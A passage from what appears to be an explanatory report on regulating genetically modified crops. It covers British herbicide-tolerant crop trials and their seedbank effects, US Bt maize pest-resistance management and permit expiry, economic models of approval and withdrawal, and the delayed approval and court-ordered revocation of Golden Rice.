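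A bad year for weeds matters more if it also depletes the seedbank, the store of living seed in the soil. Firbank, Rothery and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant cropping systems on weed seedbanks*, sampled the same fields for two more years, during which farmers grew non-GM crops on both halves. For each field they took the difference between the logarithms of the two seed counts. They then averaged these differences across fields and converted the average, *D*, back into a ratio:

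R = 10ᴰ.

A ratio of 1 means the two halves had the same amount of seed, and 0.8 means the GM half had 20 per cent less. The table shows the ratios for all weeds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Crop | Before sowing | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 0.89 (0.76–1.05) | 0.79 (0.67–0.92) | 0.95 (0.81–1.11) |
| Maize | 1.11 (0.97–1.28) | 1.23 (1.00–1.50) | 1.33 (1.06–1.68) |
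| Spring rape | 0.99 (0.77–1.28) | 0.78 (0.66–0.94) | 0.80 (0.67–0.95) |

The result for spring rape is the clearest. The two halves of each field started with about the same amount of weed seed in the soil, and after a single GM crop, the GM half had about a fifth less for at least two years. GM winter rape also affected the seedbank for at least two years. In beet and maize, the halves already differed slightly before sowing. Those differences could easily be due to chance, but buried seed lasts for years, so they may account for part of the later difference.

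By the second year, the total weed seedbanks in GM and conventional beet had almost converged. Firbank and colleagues could not explain why and suggested that it may have been chance. The results also varied by species. After two years, the GM beet fields still had only half as much seed of redshank, a common arable weed, as the conventional ones.

The effects passed up the food chain to the animals that eat weeds or their remains, and to their predators, but not always in the same direction. The Nature Institute, in a summary of the research, reports 50 per cent more springtails in GM beet in August, probably because these tiny soil animals were feeding on the weeds that glyphosate had killed. The trials did not measure effects on birds, but the researchers predicted that the loss of weed seed in beet "would markedly reduce important food resources for granivorous [seed-eating] farmland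 birds".

Squire stresses that all these effects were small compared with the differences in wildlife between crops. Switching a field from beet to maize could change its wildlife more than switching from ordinary beet to GM beet.

### Maize and the atrazine dispute

Maize came out differently because conventional growers relied on atrazine and other triazine herbicides, which left fewer weeds than the GM system did. The EU was about to withdraw atrazine, so the trials had compared GM maize with a way of growing maize that would soon be illegal.

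Because of this, the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee called the maize comparison unsatisfactory and invalid, and wanted no commercial planting until scientists had tested the crop again, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). That same month, Joe Perry and other members of the trial team published a re-analysis in *Nature*, concluding that the ban would probably reduce the advantage of GM maize but not remove it. Few farmers in the trials had grown maize without triazines, however, so this conclusion rests on much less evidence than the main result.

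Splitting each field at random makes the comparison of the two systems reliable, but a regulator cannot use it to predict what the alternative to a GM crop will be in five years. The trials measured the effect of GM maize relative to conventional maize as it was grown in 2000–2002. When the rules for conventional maize changed, the size of that effect changed too, although the GM crop was the same.

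### The decisions of 2004

In January 2004 the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), the government's statutory adviser, gave its opinion. SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results* (2004) reprints a note of the advice. ACRE expected adverse effects on weeds, and probably on animals higher up the food chain, such as farmland birds, if farmers grew GM beet and spring rape as in the trials. It expected no such effects from GM maize, but advised three conditions: farmers should manage the crop as in the trials, the consequences of losing atrazine should be studied, and farmers' management of conventional maize should be monitored until the GM maize's EU consent ran out in 2006.

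Ministers largely followed this advice. On 9 March, Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, told Parliament that the government would oppose commercial growing of the beet and the spring rape under the management tested, and would accept the maize with conditions. Three weeks later Bayer CropScience, which had bought Aventis's crop business, gave up its plan to sell the maize in Britain, so the only crop that had passed the test never reached British farmers. Bayer blamed the conditions and the prospect of further delay, which it said would make an already ageing variety uneconomic. The consent was due for renewal in 2006, so Bayer could count on about two seasons of sales.

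The maize could have been withdrawn if it had caused problems, because it leaves no wild populations in Britain. Oilseed rape is much harder to remove because it sheds seed that can sprout in later crops, and Squire writes that wild-growing rape can persist for more than ten years on waysides and disturbed ground. In 2003 his team warned that rape sown on the trial fields only two years after the GM crop might not stay below an impurity limit of 1 per cent, let alone the 0.5 per cent the EU was considering. The government asked farmers not to sow rape on those fields that year.

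Containment also failed in small ways during the trials. Glyphosate tolerance appeared at low frequency in conventional rape, and routine tests found small amounts of seed with antibiotic resistance in GM seed lots. The trial had therefore put genes into fields where nobody had planned to put them, though Squire expected these impurities to have very minor ecological effects.

### From fields to landscapes

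*Dedicated biomass crops can enhance biodiversity in the arable landscape*, another later study, notes that the effects of the GM crops did not vary with year, site or region. The results therefore probably hold for other British fields under the same management. It is harder to infer what would have happened if farmers across a whole region had adopted the crops.

Farmers choose which fields to plant with a GM crop, and their choices affect how much it changes a region. Before the trial results came out, Andrew Watkinson and colleagues modelled how GM beet, weeds and seed-eating birds interact. They found that the regional effect depends on whether farmers with weedy fields are more likely to adopt the crop. Suppose, for example, that a region has two fields of equal size, one with 900 weed seeds per square metre and the other with 100, and that the GM crop halves the number. The region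 loses 5 per cent of its weed seed if only the cleaner field switches, but 45 per cent if only the weedy one does. A trial that assigns the crop at random can measure the halving accurately but cannot show which farmers would switch.

Effects could also build up over time, but each trial field grew a GM crop only once. Firbank and colleagues expected the differences after maize and spring rape to grow from one rotation to the next if farmers kept managing the crops the same way. If each rape crop left 20 per cent less seed than a conventional one would have, and nothing made up for the loss, three rotations would cut the seedbank to about half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In practice something might well offset the loss, since weeds often produce more seed per plant when they have less competition. Two years of follow-up are too short to show whether the effects build up.

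Farmers might also have used the crops differently after approval. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, one scientist argued that farmers could easily make up for the losses, for example by letting weeds grow along field edges. ACRE limited its conclusions to crops managed as they were in the trials. Squire accepted that farmers could compensate but doubted that they would do so voluntarily, since they had already adopted winter cereals and stronger herbicides despite the harm to wildlife. The trials could not show which view was right, because both are predictions about what farmers would do after approval.

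American growers, unlike British ones, have since grown glyphosate-tolerant sugar beet commercially. They adopted it from 2008, and within about two years it covered nearly all of the country's beet area. This shows how attractive the crop is to growers but provides little evidence about its effects on farmland birds, because such rapid adoption left few conventional fields for comparison. America's farmland and wildlife also differ from Britain's.

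Longer experience with herbicide-tolerant crops is less reassuring than the British plot trials. Resistant weeds became widespread where American farmers sprayed glyphosate on tolerant crops year after year, and no trial that grew each crop once could have detected that. Schütte, Eckerstorfer and colleagues (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Herbicide resistance and biodiversity* and found that it did not support claims of consistent benefits from these crops. They also count pesticide use and more intensive farming among the main causes of biodiversity loss. Their review covers several crops and countries, so it is better evidence for the general concern than for any particular forecast about British beet.

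### How much the trials settled

ACRE had to judge whether the GM crops would harm the environment more than the crops they replaced. The trials were decisive on that question for beet and spring rape. Scientists had previously only been able to argue about whether the new sprays would leave fewer weeds. The trials measured an effect large enough to change the advice and provided a convincing explanation of its cause.

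The trials did much less to answer Demont and colleagues' question of whether the lasting damage from GM beet would cost more than about one euro per household a year. Much of that worry concerned genes moving into wild beet, and ACRE pointed out that the trials had no remit to study gene flow. The seedbank results are relevant to lasting damage because they show how much seed remains in the soil after the crop has gone. For beet, most of the overall difference between GM and conventional crops had disappeared after two years. But nobody knew how many fewer birds there would be for a given loss of seed, or how much households would pay to keep them.

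The results also fit awkwardly with the law under which ministers used them, because a conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant variety, such as Clearfield rapeseed, could go on sale without any such trial. ACRE expected similar results from conventionally bred varieties, and Chris Pollock, who chaired the trials' steering committee, made much the same point in The Scientist's *Mixed results in GM crop trial*.

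Britain did not take the next step under the directive's principle, which would have been to let farmers in some districts grow GM beet while those in other districts kept to conventional beet, and to count birds in both for several rotations. This would have tested the prediction about birds directly, but it would have cost more and been harder to reverse if the prediction had proved correct.

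## Insect-resistant maize in the United States: approval with an expiry date

American farmers were already growing GM maize while British scientists were still planning their trials. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides in the United States, registered the first insect-resistant variety in 1995. Its permits for these crops expire after a set number of years, so the agency has to decide again whether to allow the crops after farmers have grown them.

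Bt maize produces bacterial toxins that kill the caterpillars or beetle larvae feeding on it but do little or no harm to most other species. The main worry was that the pests would become resistant. EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* explains that the risk is high because the plants produce toxin in most of their tissues all season and some of the main pests eat almost nothing but maize or cotton. The few insects that can survive the toxin therefore leave most of the offspring.

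For farmers who grow Bt maize, resistance is mostly a lost benefit, because the seed is no longer worth its price. But insects can stay resistant after farmers stop planting it. Organic growers, who have long used Bt as a spray, would then lose a mild pesticide even though they never planted a GM crop, and that loss is an irreversible cost.

Entomologists knew that pests could become resistant, but not how fast. Tabashnik (2025), in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*, recalls that modellers in 1997 predicted resistance in as few as three years. The speed depends on three factors that only wide planting can test together: how common the resistance genes are in wild insects, how well insects that carry them survive, and how much of the landscape farmers plant with the crop.

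### Resistance in a real-options model

In a 2003 book chapter, Benoît Morel, Scott Farrow, Felicia Wu and Elizabeth Casman applied real-options theory to Bt maize. They wanted an analytical version of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should guard against serious harm before the science is settled. *The Option Value of Scientific Uncertainty on Pest-Resistance Development of Transgenic Crops* (Wesseler, 2002) describes an earlier version of their model, presented in 2001. In that version, the crop's net benefit follows a geometric Brownian motion, as in the beet model, but also takes sudden jumps that represent growing pest resistance. The irreversible cost is the possible spread of the crop's genes.

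In a model of this kind, the hurdle rate supplies the precaution. An invented example shows what resistance does to the threshold. Take the beet paper's interest rates and a benefit with no trend and a volatility of 20 per cent, which give a hurdle rate of 1.286. Let λ be the chance per year of planting that resistance ends the benefit for good. Immediate release then requires

minimum annual benefit = 1.286 × (0.105 + λ) × (I − R),

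where I − R is the net irreversible cost, counted as a lump sum. Without resistance, the annual benefit must be at least 13.5 per cent of that cost. If the crop can be expected to work for 20 years, the minimum is 20 per cent. It is 26 per cent for ten years and 56 per cent for three. The regulator therefore needs a good estimate of λ, which is what nobody had before farmers planted the crop.

Wesseler objected that this model, like an earlier one of his own, treats resistance as inevitable. He drew on a review by Christopher Gilligan, a Cambridge plant epidemiologist, who pointed out that resistance may occur but may also break down. To allow for both views, Wesseler used geometric Brownian motion to model benefits that keep growing and mean reversion to model benefits that resistance erodes. He then applied both models to herbicide-tolerant rapeseed, using French data.

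The choice of process reversed the decision. Benefits of 1.32 exceeded the hurdle of 1.30 under mean reversion but fell well short of the 2.43 required under geometric Brownian motion. A combined process gave a hurdle of 1.31, just low enough to justify release. This is weak support for his view that the uncertainty matters little, especially since he set the net irreversible cost to one for simplicity. Oddly, mean reversion, which represents resistance, favours release because it leaves less to gain from waiting.

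### Refuges and expiring permits

EPA had an intermediate step between the laboratory and the market. For field tests of ten acres or more, it issued short-term registrations that limited the acreage and required containment, according to *Implicit Precaution* (2018). The commercial registrations that followed also had a time limit. The first for Bt maize were due to lapse in April 2001, but EPA planned to extend them to that September because it had not finished its review. It then renewed them until 15 October 2008, according to its *Biopesticides Registration Action Document* (2001). For 22 maize registrations, EPA (2010) later proposed terms of 5, 8 or 12 years, and sometimes 15, depending on each product's risk of resistance.

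Growers also had to plant a refuge, an area of ordinary maize where insects without resistance can survive. Suppose one copy in 1,000 of an insect gene protects against the toxin, and an insect needs two protective copies to survive on Bt maize. Among a million larvae, about one has two protective copies, 2,000 have one, and the rest have none. If farmers plant only Bt maize, only insects with two copies survive, and all their offspring are resistant. If 5 per cent of the maize is ordinary, about 50,000 of the million larvae survive there. The resistant insect will almost certainly mate with one of these, and their offspring, with a single copy, will die on Bt maize.

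The table shows how many generations pass before more than half of the insects are resistant, if the insects spread evenly over both kinds of maize and mate at random.

| Survival on Bt maize of insects with one copy | 5 per cent refuge | 20 per cent refuge |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 60 | about 260 |
| One in ten | 7 | 18 |

For a pest with two generations a year, 60 generations take 30 years and seven take three and a half. The refuge works much better if the plants make enough toxin to kill insects with one copy of the resistance gene, which entomologists call a high dose.

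The same arithmetic explains why a small trial reveals so little about resistance. If a test plot covers 1 per cent of a region's maize, the other 99 per cent is a refuge. Even if one in ten insects with one copy of the resistance gene survives on the plot, the gene becomes only about 0.1 per cent more common each generation, far too little for a trial to detect.

In the Corn Belt, EPA's current rules require a 20 per cent refuge for maize with one toxin, but only 5 per cent for a pyramid, a variety with two or more toxins against the same pest. An insect has to resist all of the toxins to do well on a pyramid. Refuges are larger in cotton regions, where the corn earworm, a caterpillar, can encounter the same toxins in both maize and cotton.

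Each grower bears the full cost of a refuge but shares the benefit with neighbours, so growers are tempted to skip it. *Keeping One Row Ahead of Bugs* (Laxminarayan and Fischer, 2004) cites evidence that 29 per cent of growers may not have complied, and suggests a fee on GM seed as an alternative. In 2010 EPA noted reports that compliance was falling. Seed companies can now sell bags with the ordinary seed already mixed in, which guarantees that farmers plant it. The companies also have to survey growers, inspect farms, monitor pests every year and act if they find resistance, so EPA relies heavily on them to find evidence against their own products.

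### Thirty cases of resistance

Tabashnik and Carrière's *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability* gives the usual test for what entomologists call practical resistance, which is that more than half of the insects in a population are resistant and the crop works less well in the field. Their *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* reported 19 cases worldwide in 2019, each a combination of one pest, one toxin and one country. By August 2024 Tabashnik had counted 30 cases among the 80 combinations that he and his colleagues had examined.

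So resistance was not inevitable over this period, as Wesseler argued, but the number of cases has kept rising, and some of the other 50 show early warnings of resistance. The European corn borer, one of the main targets of Bt maize, remained susceptible for more than two decades. The first report of its resistance anywhere came from Canada in 2019, according to *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops*.

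The best evidence that refuges delay resistance comes from Bt cotton and a pest called the pink bollworm. In India, where refuges were scarce, the pest became resistant to two toxins in less than ten years. In China, resistance rose while refuges were scarce and fell when they became more common. American growers planted refuges for the first ten years, then combined Bt cotton with releases of billions of sterile moths. The pest never became resistant there and was gone by 2018. These countries differ in many ways, but the decline in China is hard to explain without refuges, and it shows that some resistance can be reversed.

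The corn earworm, by contrast, now resists several older toxins in the United States. *Bt Corn Stands Strong Against Insect Threats* (Martin, 2026) describes field trials in South Carolina in which maize with a newer toxin, Vip3A, was the best protected. Tabashnik warns that if pests resist two of the toxins in a three-toxin crop, it is in effect a single-toxin crop, and researchers have already found early signs of resistance to Vip3A.

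EPA has been slow to respond to resistance. In a position paper, EPA (2018) lists late action among the system's problems. In 2020 the agency proposed to phase out many older varieties and to double the ordinary seed in blends from 5 to 10 per cent. The corn growers' association, NCGA (2020), replied that removing some pyramids would push growers towards a few remaining products and so speed up resistance to those. In 2021 EPA revised the plan to keep the pyramids and phase down single-toxin maize over two or three years, while retaining the larger refuge. EPA (2021) expected to finalise the framework in 2022, but its published refuge table still gives 5 per cent for blended pyramids.

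For corn rootworms, beetles whose larvae eat the roots, EPA had already adopted a separate framework that phases out single-toxin products. But since 2016, EPA has not required companies to sample rootworms at random locations. Companies now report on fields with unexpected damage instead, which is cheaper but detects resistance only after it has begun to hurt farmers.

Companies keep introducing new toxins. EPA's *Current and Previously Registered Section 3 Plant-Incorporated Protectant (PIP) Registrations* (2025) lists several registered for maize in 2024 and 2025. New toxins reduce the loss when an old one fails, but they also make it easier to tolerate poor refuges.

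### Monarch butterflies and StarLink

In May 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that pollen from Bt maize could kill the caterpillars of monarch butterflies. In the laboratory, they fed caterpillars milkweed leaves dusted with the pollen (van den Belt, *Debating the Precautionary Principle*, 2003). These caterpillars grew more slowly and more of them died. The experiment did not show how many wild monarchs would eat enough of the pollen to be harmed.

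In field studies published in 2001, researchers measured that exposure by counting pollen on milkweed in and around maize fields and checking whether caterpillars were feeding there while the maize shed its pollen. They concluded that the common varieties had a negligible effect on monarch populations. The pollen of an early type called event 176 was much more toxic, but farmers grew little of that type. When EPA renewed the permits that year, it found no impact on monarch populations but still asked for long-term studies.

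Biologists may not have needed the crop's release to settle most of the monarch dispute, which is often described as a false alarm that field evidence corrected. The Cornell test required only pollen, leaves and caterpillars, and ordinary maize sheds pollen too, so biologists could have measured most of the exposure before 1996. Release could mainly add evidence of effects on whole populations over many years. Most of the monarch question was therefore suited to passive learning, but regulators and companies left it until after release.

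StarLink, a Bt maize from Aventis, failed differently. The EPA registered it in 1998 for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food, because the agency could not rule out that its toxin, Cry9C, caused allergies. Keeping it out of food depended on farmers and grain dealers separating it from other maize. StarLink covered less than 1 per cent of the American maize area, but tests in September 2000 found traces of it in taco shells.

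Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and Aventis tried to buy back the harvest. Grain handlers and exporters had to test shipments and divert the contaminated ones. EPA lists the registration as cancelled in 2001, but traces kept turning up in the grain supply for years. Health investigators examined people who thought they had reacted to StarLink and found no evidence that Cry9C was responsible. The authorities therefore learned much more from the release about how grain moves through the food system than about whether the toxin was dangerous. They also learned that keeping a first release small does not contain it if the product mixes with other growers' grain.

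### When withdrawal can replace caution

Economists have a general model for choosing between strict approval and later correction. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, start with a planner who does not know whether a product is good or bad. Let *q* be the planner's current probability that it is good. Before release, the planner can pay for tests that move *q* up or down. After release, use itself brings information, possibly at a different speed. The best policy consists of three fixed thresholds:

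- abandon the product during testing if *q* falls to *s*;
- release it if *q* rises to *S*;
- withdraw it after release if *q* falls to *z*, which lies between *s* and *S*.

Because *z* is lower than *S*, a regulator may rightly keep a product on the market with evidence that would not have been enough to approve it. If a good product brings a gain of 10 and a bad one a loss of 20, use breaks even when *q* is two-thirds. The planner should tolerate a somewhat lower *q* after release, because keeping the product in use also provides information.

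Without liability or regulation, a firm would not follow these thresholds. In the model it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so it would release at once and never withdraw. Liability makes the firm pay while a bad product is on sale, so it has a reason to withdraw without being ordered to. But liability also lowers the return on testing, and can discourage firms from developing products that largely benefit other people. A regulator with the power to order withdrawal can enforce *z* directly. The firm keeps its profits until withdrawal, and if testing is cheap it may test for longer, since stronger evidence at release postpones any withdrawal. Requiring approval before release lets the regulator set *S* as well, though the firm still decides how much testing to pay for.

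The best mix depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If that benefit is small, Henry and colleagues recommend the ideal approval and withdrawal thresholds, plus some liability to discourage excessive testing. If it is large, they would drop liability and make both thresholds more lenient, so the firm has enough reason to develop the product.

Liability works better for a case like StarLink than for pest resistance. Investigators could trace StarLink's Cry9C protein to one company, but thousands of growers and several companies contribute to resistance. An insect that adapts to one company's toxin may also survive another's.

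The case for leniency also leans on an assumption that fits neither crop. In the basic model, withdrawal costs nothing and ends the harm immediately. In the invented two-period example, if withdrawal removes a share *u* of the damage, full release is worth

8 − 0.3 × 30 × (1 − *u*)

as long as *u* is above one-third; below that, it is better to keep the benefits and live with the damage. If time alone reveals the truth, waiting is worth 7, so release is better only if *u* exceeds eight-ninths. If only release can reveal it, release beats waiting whatever *u* is.

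Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a case closer to Bt maize, in which information comes only from carrying out an activity that is costly to undo. They ask when a regulator should commit not to reopen the decision at all. EPA made the opposite commitment by putting expiry dates on its permits. In principle, this makes withdrawal more credible, because a permit ends unless the agency renews it. But growers depend on the seed by the time the date arrives, and two of the maize toxin traits that EPA registered in 1996, MON 810 and Bt11, still had active registrations in July 2025. EPA has mostly used the expiry dates to tighten the conditions of use.

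## Golden Rice and other delayed crops: the cost of waiting

The EPA let farmers grow Bt maize before anyone knew how fast pests would become resistant to it. But Golden Rice took about two decades to be approved for growing anywhere, even though it would mainly benefit children's health rather than farm profits.

The body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce in their leaves but not in the grain. Golden Rice has added genes that restart beta-carotene production in the grain, turning it yellow. Its inventors, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, had a prototype in 1999 and donated the technology for humanitarian use. They hoped to help families who live mostly on rice and eat little fruit, vegetables or meat. More than 125 million children under five lack vitamin A. Every year the deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children, more than half of whom die within a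 year. It also weakens many more children's defences against infections such as measles.

### India's delay and the cost it implies

The beet researchers started from a crop's benefits and asked how much lasting damage a regulator should tolerate. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) applies the same kind of rule in reverse. It starts from India's delay in approving Golden Rice and asks how costly the government must have thought the rice to be for the delay to make sense, an amount the paper calls the perceived cost.

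Wesseler and Zilberman took their health figures from earlier work on India by Alexander Stein and colleagues, who measured harm in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. Vitamin A deficiency caused the loss of about 2.3 million DALYs a year in India, including those from some 71,600 child deaths. On Stein's pessimistic assumptions, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 DALYs a year, or 9 per cent of the total. Wesseler and Zilberman valued each DALY saved at only $500. The costs they counted were $15.6 million for a publicity campaign and about $125,000 a year for extra breeding work. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits over all future years exceed these costs by $2.76 billion, referred to below as N.

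The government in the model does not know whether its fears are justified. With probability *q*, set at one-half, they are unfounded and the perceived cost is zero. The answer arrives at a random moment, with a chance of *h* = 0.1 a year, so the expected wait is ten years. A dollar received when the answer comes is worth *h*/(μ + *h*) today, on average, where μ is the discount rate. That is about 77 cents. A government that waits, and introduces the rice only if its fears prove unfounded, can therefore expect

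*q* × N × *h*/(μ + *h*) = 0.5 × 2.76 × 0.77 ≈ $1.07 billion.

Introducing the rice at once is worth N − G, where G is the perceived cost. Waiting is better only if G exceeds

G\* = N × [μ + (1 − *q*)*h*]/(μ + *h*) ≈ $1.70 billion.

Spread over ten years, this comes to $199 million a year, or less than 20 cents per Indian. Under Stein's optimistic assumptions, it would be about $1.36 billion a year.

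The yearly perceived cost looks much larger than the benefits of Golden Rice, which average about $82 million a year, only because Wesseler and Zilberman spread the cost over one decade while the benefits continue indefinitely. If the perceived cost also continued indefinitely, it would be about $50 million a year.

G also has to be an average over the two possibilities. In the model, a government rejects the rice if its fears prove right, which makes sense only if the damage would exceed N, and $1.70 billion does not. At even odds, an average of $1.70 billion means damage of about $3.4 billion if the fears are right.

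This model's hurdle rate is 1.63, meaning that immediate introduction makes sense only if N is at least 1.63 times G. The rate rises towards 2 as the expected answer gets closer. Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that opponents gain most by raising doubts just before a decision, whether or not the facts support the doubts. That may be true, but a regulator who expects to know the truth next year also has a good reason to wait, because a short delay does little harm.

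In this model, the answer comes whether or not anyone grows the rice, so learning is passive. The table applies the formula to other assumptions to show the perceived cost, in billions of dollars, needed to justify waiting.

| Chance that the fears are unfounded | Answer expected in ten years | Answer expected in two years | No answer without release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 2.12 | 1.98 | 2.76 |
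| 50 per cent | 1.70 | 1.46 | 2.76 |
| 70 per cent | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.76 |

In the last column waiting has no value, so only a perceived cost as large as the whole net benefit can justify it.

Wesseler and Zilberman estimate that India lost 1.4 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) because Golden Rice was delayed from 2002 to 2012, or 2.0 million if later years are not discounted. DALYs measure years of healthy life lost, many of them to illness, so the figure does not mean 1.4 million deaths. Valuing each DALY at $500 and subtracting costs, they put the loss at about $707 million.

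The calculation infers what the Indian government must have believed, if it weighed costs and benefits as the model assumes. It contains no evidence about the rice's actual hazards. The government would have delayed whether it correctly foresaw $4 billion of damage or believed a false claim about it. Wesseler and Zilberman also allow that officials may have cared about re-election, budgets or side-payments. If so, part of the $1.70 billion reflects the political disadvantages of approval rather than beliefs about the rice. They nevertheless treat the sum as a measure of the opposition's economic power. They also suggest that campaigners prolong the controversy for the donations, but concede that nobody has properly studied the Indian opposition's motives.

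### When delay does permanent harm

A child whom Golden Rice saves from blindness keeps her sight even if farmers later stop growing it. In the beet model, her sight is an irreversible benefit (R). In *The Santaniello theorem of irreversible benefits*, Wesseler (2009) argued that such benefits weigh more than reversible ones, just as irreversible costs do. According to the theorem, irreversible benefits can justify introducing a GM crop immediately even when an ordinary cost-benefit test, which treats all costs and benefits as reversible, would reject it.

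The extra weight comes from the hurdle rate in the beet rule. At a rate of 1.67, each additional euro of R lowers the required reversible benefit, W, by €1.67. Once R reaches I, the requirement falls to zero, and irreversibility is no longer a reason for the regulator to wait.

In the invented two-period example, waiting was worth 7 and irreversible release 2 under passive learning. If a period's delay also caused separate permanent losses of more than 5, release would be better, even with a 30 per cent chance of damage that nobody could stop.

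This argument is weak for most GM crops. For Bt maize in France, Wesseler estimates irreversible benefits at €0.81 per hectare and reversible ones at €204. For Golden Rice in India, about 74 per cent of the health benefits are irreversible, mainly because the rice would prevent deaths and permanent eye damage. These irreversible benefits are worth $2.07 billion, so under the beet rule they would justify release even if it caused almost that much irreversible damage, however high the hurdle rate. Wesseler and Zilberman give irreversible benefits no extra weight in their own threshold, because they treat the benefits as certain and so count only the total.

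In *Comment on Demont, Wesseler and Tollens*, Hanson complained that it was unclear whether the beet researchers meant "irreversibility" or the "irreversibility effect", the planner's reason for caution. The difference matters here too, because blindness is permanent but favours early release only if release would do less lasting damage. The theorem removes the presumption in favour of waiting, but the regulator still does not know the value of I.

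### Breeding delays, diets and supplements

The estimate for India starts in 2002, when supporters expected the first commercial varieties. Critics such as the anthropologist Glenn Stone objected that no variety was ready then, or for many years afterwards. If breeders could not have delivered one before 2012, regulation caused none of the losses between 2002 and 2012. The lack of approval would also not be evidence of the government's beliefs, because it had no crop to approve.

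Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that regulation itself slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each "event", a single insertion of the new genes, separately. Because each approval is expensive, developers chose one event and crossed it into local varieties, when they might have tested several in parallel. The point is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the delay regulation caused.

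Some of the delay had biological causes. In 2017 Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues reported that one Golden Rice event, crossed into the popular Indian variety Swarna, gave stunted plants with poor yields because the new genes had been inserted into one of the rice's own genes. Parallel testing might have exposed the problem sooner, as Wesseler and Zilberman's argument suggests. Even so, 2002 looks far too early as a starting date, and the figure of 1.4 million DALYs is better read as an estimate of the harm from delaying a finished crop by ten years than as a measure of the harm Indian regulators caused.

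The starting date matters for other delayed crops too. Kikulwe, Wesseler and Falck-Zepeda applied the tolerable-cost rule to a GM banana for Uganda when field trials had barely begun, so they were forecasting what delay might cost. Jin and colleagues estimated the cost of postponing Bt rice in China. Two varieties had received government biosafety certificates in 2009 but not permission for commercial growing, so it is easier to blame the authorities for the lost benefits.

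People also disagree about whether Golden Rice provides enough vitamin A. Greenpeace argued in 2005 that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of it a day to get enough. That figure assumed the child had no other source of the vitamin, and breeders have since raised the beta-carotene content from 1.6 micrograms per gram to up to 35 in the best lines. The line the Philippines approved contains far less, and the American food regulator judged the level too low to justify a nutrition claim on a label. But American labelling rules are based on American portions, and a child who eats rice at every meal gets much more vitamin A from it.

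The most direct evidence came from a trial with Chinese schoolchildren, in which 60 grams of the rice supplied about 60 per cent of their recommended intake of vitamin A. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 because of problems with consent and ethical approval, but it did not find the measurements wrong. Even if they were right, children with the poorest diets might get less vitamin A from the rice, because the body needs some fat to absorb beta-carotene and those diets contain little.

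Families also have to want the rice. Critics point out that most Asians avoid brown rice and may avoid yellow rice too. Lomborg (2013), who supports Golden Rice, answers that brown rice tastes different and spoils easily, and that many Asian dishes are already yellow with turmeric or saffron. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a study that linked Filipino consumers' acceptance to communication and to how easily they thought they could buy the rice. Such surveys are weak evidence about what people will cook every day.

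Vitamin capsules, fortified foods and more varied diets can also treat vitamin A deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman reply that these have existed for many years without solving the problem, and that Golden Rice would cost only $3 to $19 per DALY saved in India, much less than the alternatives. They accept that deficiency has fallen in some places, including the Philippines, while remaining common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. This somewhat weakens their estimate of the cost of delay, which assumes that the benefits continue forever once farmers have adopted the rice. If capsules or rising incomes reduce the deficiency, the rice can prevent less of it and delay does less harm.

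### Approval and reversal in the Philippines

The Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for growing. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had assessed it in 2018. *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* dates the Philippine permits to May 2019 for field trials, December 2019 for use as food and July 2021 for commercial propagation.

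In the first release, 17 sites harvested just over 100 tonnes in late 2022, according to *From potential to progress* (2023), an article from the Genetic Literacy Project, a group that favours the technology. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the national rice crop. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), which ran the programme, used the harvest mainly for promotion and gave much of it to households with young children or pregnant women at risk of deficiency. It hoped that Golden Rice would make up a tenth of national production by 2027.

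Withdrawal at that stage would have been fairly easy. Rice mostly pollinates itself, and anyone can spot yellow grains after milling, which makes stray Golden Rice much easier to trace than StarLink maize was. But farmers save and exchange seed, so each season of wider planting would have made a complete recall harder.

Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, have campaigned against GM crops in the Philippines since 2002, according to *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts*. In October 2022 they asked the Supreme Court for a Writ of Kalikasan, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court passed the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the permits for Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant on 17 April 2024.

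The judges relied on the precautionary principle, citing the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects and the threat of serious and irreversible damage to the environment (Pulta, 2024, *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*). They also ordered government agencies to strengthen risk assessment and monitoring. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* quotes the court's view that grave threats arise "because of the conflicting scientific views and uncertainties". This reasoning is weak because disagreement can justify closer investigation but does not show how likely or how large the damage is. A crop with determined opponents will also seldom be free of disagreement.

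Greenpeace (2024) welcomed the ruling, saying it amounted to a moratorium. The national science academy objected in *766 more national scientists academicians and top scientists* (NAST PHL, 2024) that the ruling "unnecessarily delays" overdue innovations. The original order also froze applications for every other GM organism, but the court dropped that part in August 2024 because the other applicants had never had a hearing.

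PhilRice then appealed to the Supreme Court. *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (Manila Bulletin, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case, the ban remained in force, and government projects to support the two crops had stopped. No decision had been reported by early October 2026.

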